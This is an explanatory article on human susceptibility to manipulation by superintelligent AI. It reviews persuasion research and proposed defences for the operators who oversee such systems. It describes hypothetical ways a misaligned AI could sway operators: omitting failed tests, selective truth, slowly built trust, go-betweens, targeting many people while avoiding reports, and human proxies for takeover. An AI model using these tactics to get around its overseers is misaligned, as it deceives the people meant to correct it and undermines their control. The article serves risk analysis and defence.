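# Human susceptibility to manipulation by superintelligent AI, and how people might be screened or protected

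## What manipulation by a superintelligent AI means, and who is at risk

A superintelligent AI is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. There is no good evidence that one exists yet. Developers can limit what such a system can do directly if they withhold network access, passwords and permissions. But people still have to test it, read its reports and decide whether to release it, and they can do things the system cannot. An AI without an internet connection could persuade an engineer to give it one. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes this as a threat to human control over AI, in which a system that cannot yet act on the world by itself might get people to act for it.

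Proposed defences include choosing operators who are hard to influence, training them, limiting their contact with the system, and building safeguards into the AI and into law. Nobody can test any of these against a superintelligent persuader, so the evidence comes from weaker systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that such systems are already more persuasive than expert humans in experimental text conversations. Conclusions about superintelligent AI have to be extrapolated from results like these, and people disagree about how far to extrapolate.

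### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether with a mathematician's proof or a swindler's pitch. Manipulation is influence that works by getting around a person's reasoning or exploiting a weakness in it. One way to manipulate people is deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Another is frightening a person into a hasty decision, which may not require any false statements.

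In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, apply this distinction to AI by dividing persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to degrade the person's decision-making. They argue that manipulation is itself harmful because it damages a person's autonomy, even when the outcome is fine. Rational persuasion does not do this harm, but it can still lead to a bad outcome, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing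 about the child's allergy.

These definitions depend on an output's likely effect, not on what the AI intends. This is sensible because most definitions of persuasion and deception rely on intention and belief, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that neither intention nor belief applies straightforwardly to a language model. Intent also makes no difference to the harm when an AI persuades an operator to skip a safety check.

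Three cases show where the definitions hold and where they start to wobble.

If an operator thinks an AI has failed a test, and the AI replies that the test has a bug and names the line, she can look, find the bug and change her mind. This is rational persuasion, and nobody should want to protect her from it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. People may be unable to inspect the reasons a superintelligent AI gives them. El-Sayed and colleagues add in a note that an argument in technical terms the listener cannot follow doesn't count as rational persuasion and veers into manipulation. The same would apply to an argument that only the AI can check, even if it is flawless. As the gap in ability widens, an operator can accept fewer honest arguments on their merits and has to take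 more of them on trust.

Suppose an AI writes a report on its own safety tests. Every sentence is true, but the report describes nine successful tests in detail and omits a tenth that went badly. El-Sayed and colleagues group this kind of cherry-picking with other ways of arranging a person's choices, and they rate the whole group as an intermediate risk, below outright deception. That rating looks too lenient here, because the reader comes away with a false belief, and if the omission serves to produce that belief, it is a form of deception.

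A milder form of one-sidedness is harder to classify. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic with 50 professional analysts. The analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. Without their knowledge, a coin toss decided which option each analyst's AI agent would favour. The agents had to argue convincingly, distort no data and give way if the evidence went against them. Analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agents had no influence. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, so the effect may be weaker in everyday work. This is probably not manipulation by the definitions above, since the arguments were open and both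 options were reasonable. Yet 52% of the analysts regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, and people can't correct for an influence they haven't noticed.

In the third case, flattery, an AI praises an operator's judgement over several weeks and asks for nothing. El-Sayed and colleagues put praise under "trust and rapport", another intermediate risk, because trust makes people more receptive to both good and bad arguments. Flattery becomes manipulative when the AI later relies on that trust instead of evidence. A reviewer reading the transcript message by message would see some polite remarks and then, much later, a reasonable-sounding request. Current models also tend to agree with and flatter their users. This tendency, known as sycophancy, can build the same trust without any plan behind it.

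El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites real health benefits and also shames a client about her body. This is a problem for any safeguard meant to block manipulation but allow honest argument, because even the people who defined the distinction cannot always apply it.

### Mildly and wildly superhuman persuaders

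Superhuman persuasion means persuading people clearly better than the best human persuaders can. The term covers two different things, and a lot of disagreement comes from mixing them up.

A mildly superhuman persuader uses argument, choice of facts, patience and trust, as people do, but it uses them better. It still needs time. A wildly superhuman persuader needs only a few words or an image to make someone do what they would otherwise never do. Elon Musk meant something like this when he wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, possibly including him. (In gaming, to "one-shot" an opponent is to defeat them with a single attack.) IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) noted that he offered no evidence.

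An online essay, *levels of superpersuasion*, ranks persuasive ability and gives arguments for and against the most extreme level. The levels start below a good salesman and rise through ordinary people and charismatic leaders to "hypnotic" influence and then arbitrary control of behaviour, where a noise could make a listener's arm move. The case for arbitrary control starts from the idea that for any action a person can perform, some state of the brain would produce it. Artificial neural networks have adversarial examples, which are innocent-looking inputs that force a particular output, and human brains might have them too. However, an attacker who builds adversarial examples typically knows the network's internals, whereas an AI in conversation learns little about the listener's brain and can send little into it. Intelligence cannot always make up for such limited access, just as a superhuman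 chess program with half its pieces loses to a mediocre player. Behaviour may also be too chaotic to steer, like the weather. The essay concludes that it would be surprising if AI persuasion went beyond that of the most charismatic leaders in history, tailored to each listener and working on many people at once.

The argument from narrow channels is fairly convincing for a short exchange of text. It gets weaker as conversations continue for months and include voice and video.

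*slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, argues that people have taken over countries using ordinary human persuasion, so an AI that was only modestly more persuasive could do the same through human proxies. The post also reports a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back. A commenter suggests that evolution has honed human persuasion far more than human mathematics, so machines may take longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics.

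Current AI systems are not clearly even mildly superhuman at persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion broadly, including everything from one-to-one argument to building relationships and founding ideologies. By that definition, Linch places current AI between the median human and the median professional, giving more weight to its modest visible effects in the world than to its strong experimental results.

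Most proposed protections assume a mildly superhuman persuader. A second operator helps only if the AI cannot sway both at once, and if the first one changes slowly enough for the second to notice. Time limits and regular interviews also depend on persuasion being gradual. These measures would achieve nothing against an AI that could persuade someone with one sentence, and the remaining options would be to keep people away from its raw output or not to build it. Assuming a mildly superhuman persuader is reasonable on present evidence, but no experiment has confirmed that assumption for systems much more capable than today's.

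### Operators, senior decision-makers and the public

Operators are the people whose jobs include conversing with, testing or supervising an AI system. There are few of them, they spend long hours with the system, and they have access that it lacks. An AI might talk an operator into passing it on a safety test, explaining away an alarming log entry, widening its permissions or copying it to an outside machine. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, could sway the people who audit it. In the AI-box experiment, a role-play based on the same concern, one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

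A more everyday example comes from Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, whom MIT Sloan quotes on a study of how people work with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. She says such systems escalate their persuasion when users challenge them, and concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." A human in the loop is a person who checks an AI's output before anyone acts on it. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from such an old model. But the mechanism deserves attention, because if questioning an answer leads to more forceful persuasion, a conscientious checker can end up more convinced without being better informed.

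Senior decision-makers, such as ministers and the heads of AI companies, may never test a system themselves, but an AI could still persuade them to release it early, remove a safeguard, give it more authority or sideline a colleague who objects. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a hypothetical example involving a senior state official. The official once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage, and the official learned to listen to it. Later, over a month, the official sees growing evidence for some claim, some of it real and some synthetic. When the official asks for the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available. The official may then think about the claim at length and independently, but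 only using material the AI has selected.

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that such persuasiveness would matter much. Politicians already have technical advisers who exaggerate the threats from their own fields, and these advisers have some influence without being "extremely persuasive". The comparison is a good guide to the AI advisers of the next few years but is less useful for superintelligence, since the commenter makes an exception for AIs that are superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making.

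The public is the third group at risk. An AI could persuade voters to oppose a law that restrains it, get people to trust it over every other source, or recruit a few devoted users to run errands for it. A low success rate matters less with voters than with operators. If each of 50 operators independently has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and one may be enough. Winning over 2% of an electorate changes the result only if the vote is close.

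Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. One likely reason is that people outside studies give an AI less attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants typically conversed for 14 minutes, which is hard to get from people who aren't paid. This should reassure election officials more than AI companies, because an AI's operators give it that kind of attention every working day.

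### How researchers measure persuasion

The typical experiment measures attitudes before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a policy, averaging three ratings from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a persuader or a control group, and asked again after the conversation. The control group talked with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Comparing the results with this "active control" removes any shift that comes merely from chatting with an AI or from answering the same question twice.

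The effect is the difference between the groups, in percentage points. If agreement rises from 50 to 62 after a persuasive conversation and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is 11 points. The analysis also adjusts for factors such as the policy under discussion. Elite human debaters had an effect of 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.8 to 9.7, which is roughly the range of true effects that fits the data. An interval that includes zero means the study has not shown an effect. Because the effect is an average, it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. An average of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 or that one person in ten moved by 80.

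An AI's effects on people's attitudes and on their actions can be uncorrelated, according to earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. They therefore ran a separate test in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so an effect of one percentage point means one extra penny donated per person. They surveyed people again months later to see whether the effects lasted. Anthropic's experiment with the analysts is closer to an operator's job because it counted changed decisions. According to Obozrevatel, analysts who already had a view abandoned it in 60% of cases when their agent argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them.

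These figures are all averages over people who were doing nothing forbidden. An average shift of 10 points on a policy question doesn't show whether one operator in fifty would switch off a monitor when an AI asked, and that one operator matters more to a laboratory than the average.

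## How a far more capable AI could influence a person

An AI that needs someone to switch off a monitor must influence that person through what they read, see or hear. It could plausibly do this in at least six ways, all of which human advisers, salesmen and con artists already use. A much more capable AI would use them better and on many more people at once. Some people also worry about inputs that bypass reasoning, but there is much less evidence for those.

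### Knowing the target and predicting the response

An AI needs information about a person to fit an argument to her. It might get this from her public posts, work messages or earlier conversations, or from what she reveals in the current one. People want and fear different things, so a reason that persuades one person may not persuade another. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that persuading someone mainly means working out what they want to get and to avoid, then choosing arguments that link agreement to those things.

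A far more capable AI will probably have the general knowledge of psychology it needs to influence people. In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), a compilation of podcast interviews, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects AI systems to have "a really good psychological model of humans". She thinks basic human psychology is no harder to learn than physics or coding. But an AI could still know little about a particular operator. Tailoring its approach to that person fails if it can't tell whom it is talking to, or if its information is stale or misleading. For example, someone's public posts may show opinions that she puts on for an audience.

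Information is more useful if the AI can also predict how the person will react. The same commenter points out that an AI able to simulate someone accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and send only the best one.

A simple model shows how much an AI could gain by drafting many messages and choosing the one it predicts will work best. Suppose it drafts *N* messages whose true effects on a person vary with standard deviation σ, and its predictions correlate with those effects at *r*. If both follow a bell curve, the chosen draft will beat an average one by *r* × σ × *m* on average, where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve, about 3.2 for 1,000 drafts and 4.9 for a million. With σ at 3 percentage points and *r* at 0.1, choosing from 1,000 drafts gains about 1 point. Choosing from a million gains only about 1.5 points, whereas raising *r* to 0.5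 with 1,000 drafts gains nearly 5. These values of σ and *r* are invented, but they illustrate that using extra computing power to write more drafts helps little unless the AI predicts this particular person well.

Another commenter doubts that persuasion is mostly a matter of choosing arguments. The cult leader Charles Manson seems to have changed his followers' values through drugs and power games, and the same words have different effects when they come from a frightening man, a small child or an AI. A useful simulation would have to capture all of that and stay accurate through a long conversation, in which every reply opens up new possibilities and errors accumulate. An AI can adjust during the conversation, but only if the person's replies show whether its approach is working.

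### Unchecked claims and selective truth

An AI can write a reply containing 40 factual claims in under a minute. If an operator needs five minutes to check each claim, checking them all will take her more than three hours. If exactly one claim is false and she checks four at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it.

This route requires the AI to produce a lot of text in a given time, for a reader who has other things to do. It exploits the time and effort that checking takes. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people probably spend the bare minimum of effort on assessing information that has no relevance to them. A false claim among routine details can look irrelevant until a decision depends on it. The route fails if the operator refuses to act on anything unchecked, or if the decision rests on a few claims that she can verify. If she discovers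 one falsehood, she may also stop believing the AI's other claims.

Fact-checking doesn't help against an AI that misleads people by choosing which true facts to show them. Suppose a monitoring system has logged 100 incidents, of which 60 suggest that an AI is misbehaving and 40 suggest that it is fine. If the AI decides which 20 the operator reads, it can show her 20 reassuring ones. To do this, the AI must control what she sees and have enough facts to choose from. The tactic exploits people's habit of judging by the evidence they have without allowing for what is missing.

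A capable persuader might prefer selecting true information to lying. Sperber and colleagues note that when true and false information would serve a communicator equally well, the truth is generally easier to manage. The operator's best defence is to draw her own random sample of the logs. If she draws 20 of the 100, the chance that all 20 are reassuring is about one in four billion. This works only if the AI cannot alter the logs or decide what goes into them.

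### Trust and go-betweens

Building trust over months takes repeated contact and real usefulness. People sensibly rely on sources that have been right before, and they come to trust those sources on questions they can't check as well as those they can. But a good record is better evidence of competence than of honesty. Sperber and colleagues consider honesty a bigger problem in communication than competence, because other people's interests rarely match ours exactly and people sometimes gain by misleading us.

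Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI is deceptive and is waiting for an occasion that matters. An honest AI and a patient, deceptive one would both answer 200 routine questions correctly, so after the 200th answer she should still put the chance at 1%. But she will probably feel much safer than she did at the start. Emotional attachment can strengthen this unwarranted feeling of safety, but an unsentimental operator is susceptible to it too.

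The plan fails if the AI makes too many mistakes, or if the operator changes jobs before coming to trust it. It can also fail if testers set up a situation where deception seems to benefit the AI and they already know the right answer. Such a test is informative only if the AI doesn't recognise it as a test.

The AI may also reach its target indirectly, by persuading one person the target trusts. People usually question a colleague less than a machine, and a colleague who sincerely believes what she is passing on shows no signs of lying. Several go-betweens can create a false impression of agreement. If three colleagues have each consulted the same AI, their manager may count their recommendations as three independent opinions.

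A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that several talented people have become attached to. They trust one another through the AI and do difficult things for it, such as winning over a politician who normally avoids computers. The commenter has the impression that young technical professionals, whose skills would be among the most useful, are surprisingly resistant to such attachment. But an AI could also recruit go-betweens in other ways.

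This route's weakness is that the go-between is an ordinary person without the AI's skill at persuasion. She may garble the argument or be unable to answer questions about it. If the target asks where the idea came from, an honest go-between will name the AI.

### Inputs that bypass reasoning

All these routes depend on the person understanding something and responding to it. An input that bypassed reasoning would be much more dangerous, since a careful operator would have nothing to evaluate. The best-known evidence that anything like this is possible comes from experiments with adversarial images, pictures with small changes calculated to make a neural network misclassify them.

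Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also affect people. Because they couldn't calculate the changes from the inner workings of a brain, as they could with a network, they relied on the fact that an image designed to fool several networks will often fool others as well. They designed each image to fool ten networks and put a layer in front of each that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does.

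They then showed pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures were unaltered, and others had changes that pushed networks towards the wrong answer. Control pictures had the same changes flipped upside down, which added a similar amount of visual clutter but had almost no effect on networks.

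People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the clean ones or the controls. In a further test, neither option was correct. For example, a participant might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane with changes that pushed networks towards "dog". Overall, people chose the targeted option significantly more often than chance. This bias was statistically significant in the quick answers but not in the slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues also report that the changes generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

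Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that, in what appears to be the same experiment, adversarial pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95% confidence interval). The effect was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.66). Other participants, who could look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked, still got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong, against 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the changes may have worked partly by obscuring useful details.

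They therefore ran three new experiments with smaller changes, no time limit and nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most convincing of the three, the picture might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices shifted depending on whether they were asked about a cat or a truck, so they weren't simply picking the clearer picture.

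Across the three experiments, people chose the targeted version on average roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The smallest changes altered each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. At that level, people in the omelette experiment chose the targeted version 52% of the time, while a neural network that had played no part in designing the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

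Researchers have also disagreed about how similarly people and networks see such images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate how networks would label a wide range of them, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and variable, and close to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Many of the images in that dispute looked much odder than the altered omelettes, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to them, but it is still a reason to be cautious about small differences in forced choices.

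These effects are very far from controlling behaviour. The participants had no stake in whether an omelette looked like a cat, so a tiny influence could change their choice. They also made few errors when asked directly what a picture showed. An operator who knows she mustn't share a password isn't evenly split between two options. Moving someone from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds by 52/48, or about 1.08. If an image multiplied an operator's odds of breaking a rule by the same factor, a 0.1% chance would become about 0.108%.

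A superintelligent AI might do better with a more accurate model of human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues compared images from two kinds of network and found that people clearly favoured those from the kind that relied more on shape, as human vision does. They also suggest that altered images might make a face look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this. Neither team tested language or tried to get anyone to act against their will.

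### One success among many targets

A method that nearly always fails can still succeed when tried on enough people, as in the earlier example of 50 operators. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of yielding to an AI, the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation assumes that each person's response is independent of everyone else's. This is unlikely to be quite true, because colleagues share training, habits and blind spots. In the extreme case, where either everyone yields or nobody does, the chance that anyone yields falls to 0.1%, but a successful attempt would then sway all 1,000 people.

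People may also differ widely around that 0.1% average. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people would never yield and the other ten each have a 10% chance of yielding. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success is about 65%. But an AI that could identify those ten would have to approach only them, and would run much less risk of discovery.

An AI that tries to manipulate many people risks discovery, because people talk to one another. Suppose it approaches people one at a time, and each has a 0.1% chance of yielding and a 1% chance of reporting the attempt, after which someone shuts the AI down. The chance that it succeeds before anyone reports it is then 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, however many people are available. If it approaches 1,000 people at once, the reports may arrive too late to stop it, and the chance that at least one person yields is then about 63%. People are also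 less likely to report an attempt they don't recognise, so selective truth and slowly built trust are harder to guard against than a blatant request.

### Reasons to doubt an AI's power to persuade

Any figure for a person's chance of yielding is a guess, and sceptics can reasonably argue that the figure should be close to zero for serious requests. An argument that works on one person may fail on another, and the same person may agree one day and refuse the next because she slept badly. An AI can also detect only a small part of what is going on in someone's head.

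Feedback is also scarce. An AI gets few chances to practise talking an operator into a serious breach of the rules, and one failed attempt may be its last, whereas a chess program can play millions of games and learn each result immediately. The AI could practise on harmless topics, where conversations are plentiful, but that skill may not transfer, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated.

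A more general argument, made by Sperber and colleagues, is that people evolved mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against being misinformed by others. If listeners lost more than they gained from communication, they would have stopped listening. Because people rely so heavily on communication, they must be good enough at deciding whom and what to believe to benefit from it on average.

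Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, develops this argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of gazelles that jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. The dogs can rely on this as a sign of fitness, because a sick or injured gazelle can't do it. Chimpanzees, by contrast, generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. Mercier concludes that vigilance allowed humans to accept far more information than other apes do. In his view, humans didn't start out gullible and gradually become sceptical.

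Some experiments seem to show the opposite. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people statements about invented-sounding words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When people were distracted from a "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true, which suggests that people believe first and check later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would have consequences if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and people no longer accepted them automatically.

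Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also monitor other people's paths without thinking, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. This kind of vigilance might fail against a patient AI, which would avoid odd behaviour and so keep an operator's attention low.

The evolutionary argument shows at most that vigilance has worked well enough against other humans. The cues people use to judge a speaker may be less reliable with an AI. A person has to make an effort to gain detailed knowledge and explain it patiently, so doing both is some evidence that they are competent and care about the listener. An AI can produce detailed, patient explanations with almost no effort.

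Mercier accepts that the modern information environment differs from the one in which people evolved, but he thinks the damage is modest. He compares it with diet, where cheap, tempting food is everywhere, yet even most overweight people exceed their ideal calorie intake by only about 10%. The comparison is reassuring about average beliefs in a population, but much less so about an operator, who might make a thousand sound decisions and then a bad one that can't be reversed.

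He also draws on studies of failed mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to *Not Born Yesterday*, the University of New England's announcement of one of his talks. But his own account suggests that propaganda's failures are a poor guide to how well conversation persuades. He told 80,000 Hours that people are stubborn when they can't tell where information comes from or argue with its source, but that with colleagues and friends they are "mostly rational" and change their minds when they hear good arguments. An operator's long exchange with an AI looks more like a conversation with a colleague or friend.

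The laboratory evidence that good arguments change minds comes largely from logic and mathematics problems with provable answers. It doesn't show what happens when an AI makes an excellent-sounding case for a false conclusion that the listener can't test. Still, Wiblin and Rodriguez describe Mercier, one of their guests, as arguing that even superhuman AI "won't be that persuasive".

Vigilance also lapses, and Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* mentions inattention as one explanation. It also describes a group of believers who don't welcome dissenters. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* recounts how Mercier once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor in need of a taxi. The stranger left a phone number for repayment, but nobody answered it. This shows that an expert on trust can fall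 for a simple story from someone with no superhuman abilities, though one case doesn't refute a theory about average behaviour.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects more bluntly. He told 80,000 Hours that the most incredible intelligence in the universe couldn't construct ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way." He is probably right, and his interviewer agreed. But his example is limited to ten words and an act that almost everyone has overwhelming reasons to refuse, so it has little bearing on whether an AI could get someone to approve a software update after sending them 100,000 words over six months.

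An off switch works only if someone decides to use it, and a persuasive AI could influence that decision. This weakens another of Caplan's reasons for calm, which is that people build machines to serve human purposes and can switch them off, so their persuasiveness hardly matters.

### Whether a modest advantage is enough

*slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI could copy history's dictators by working through human proxies, without needing words that have a near-magical effect on people. The AI could back many proxies at once and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. The post describes the heads of AI companies as obvious early targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and they control systems that write software and talk to enormous numbers of people.

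The historical examples leave out the many ambitious people who, unlike Lenin, got nowhere. The post acknowledges that most of them fail and that luck plays a part, and its answer is a portfolio of proxies. If each of 100 proxies had an independent 1% chance of taking over a country, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But independence is much less plausible here than among 1,000 operators, because would-be rulers compete for the same positions, they watch and expose one another, and one exposed plot puts everyone on guard.

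A proxy who wins control of an army may also stop obeying the AI that helped him, because he may no longer need it and may have plans of his own. According to the post, modern surveillance should help dictators control their subordinates, but that doesn't help an AI control the dictator unless the AI also runs the surveillance. Rivals may have persuasive AIs too, and one commenter expects power to become more evenly spread if AI makes everyone better at persuasion.

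The argument shows that modest superiority could be enough for an AI to take over a country, but not that the attempt would be likely to work. The argument is stronger for smaller goals. An AI could gain wider permissions without a loyal dictator if one person with the right access made one bad decision, and that person may never learn that anything went wrong.

Even when an AI needs only one of many people to yield, a modest advantage in persuasion matters less than whether the others report it. Suppose the AI doubles each person's chance of yielding from 0.1% to 0.2%. If nobody reports anything, the chance of at least one success among 1,000 people rises from 63% to about 86%. If the AI approaches them one at a time, each has a 1% chance of reporting it, and the first report stops it, the chance rises from 9% to about 17%. With a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of success is under 4%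 even after the doubling.

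## What controlled experiments have measured

The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is probably by Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 text conversations. They preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their analysis plans before collecting any data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report the most striking one.

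### AI against expert human persuaders

The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. A web platform matched each participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral control chat. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information.

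Hackenburg and colleagues sought skilled human opponents. They began with ordinary people recruited online, then held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

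Everyone except the ordinary recruits competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. It averaged £8 to £10 and was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and preparation | Effect on attitudes (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | 132 | £12; none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
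| Tournament winners | 87 | £24; about 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140; topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30; about 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30; about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group, with an average effect of about 13 points. Skill mattered among the humans, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the ordinary recruits. Despite their experience and having the highest pay, the canvassers did no better than amateurs who had won a tournament. One possible reason is that canvassers usually speak to people but had to type in this experiment.

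Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments, to check whether a few individuals outdid the AI even though the average human did not. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes outliers look less extreme. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

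AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of humans. Some of these participants probably started near the midpoint and would have crossed it anyway, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%.

AI outperformed human persuaders on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show which participants were easiest to persuade.

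### Speed, length and the number of claims

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether human persuaders could do the same. They invited the debaters back, and 43 came. A coaching tool let the debaters talk with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

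Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second, the team made some of the AI persuaders write messages of roughly human length and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

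Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text helps because it contains more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis allowed for the number of claims, AI and humans no longer differed clearly in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much.

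This is good evidence that volume matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims does. The experiment reduced message length and speed together, so nobody knows which had more effect, and it never varied the number of claims separately. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each debater's conversation, a 54% increase, so coached debaters must have made only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them, so something besides the number of claims must have helped the debaters or held the slowed AI back.

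Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, as much as from accurate ones. An operator who resembled these participants would do badly if she relied on a sense that something was off to detect false claims. She might do better in her own specialty, where she has more knowledge to check the claims against.

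### Getting people to act

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children, a familiar cause for the canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. The experiment pitted them against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and the AI by 21.3.

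Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 points. The difference of 14.7 points is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. It arose partly because more people donated and partly because donors gave more.

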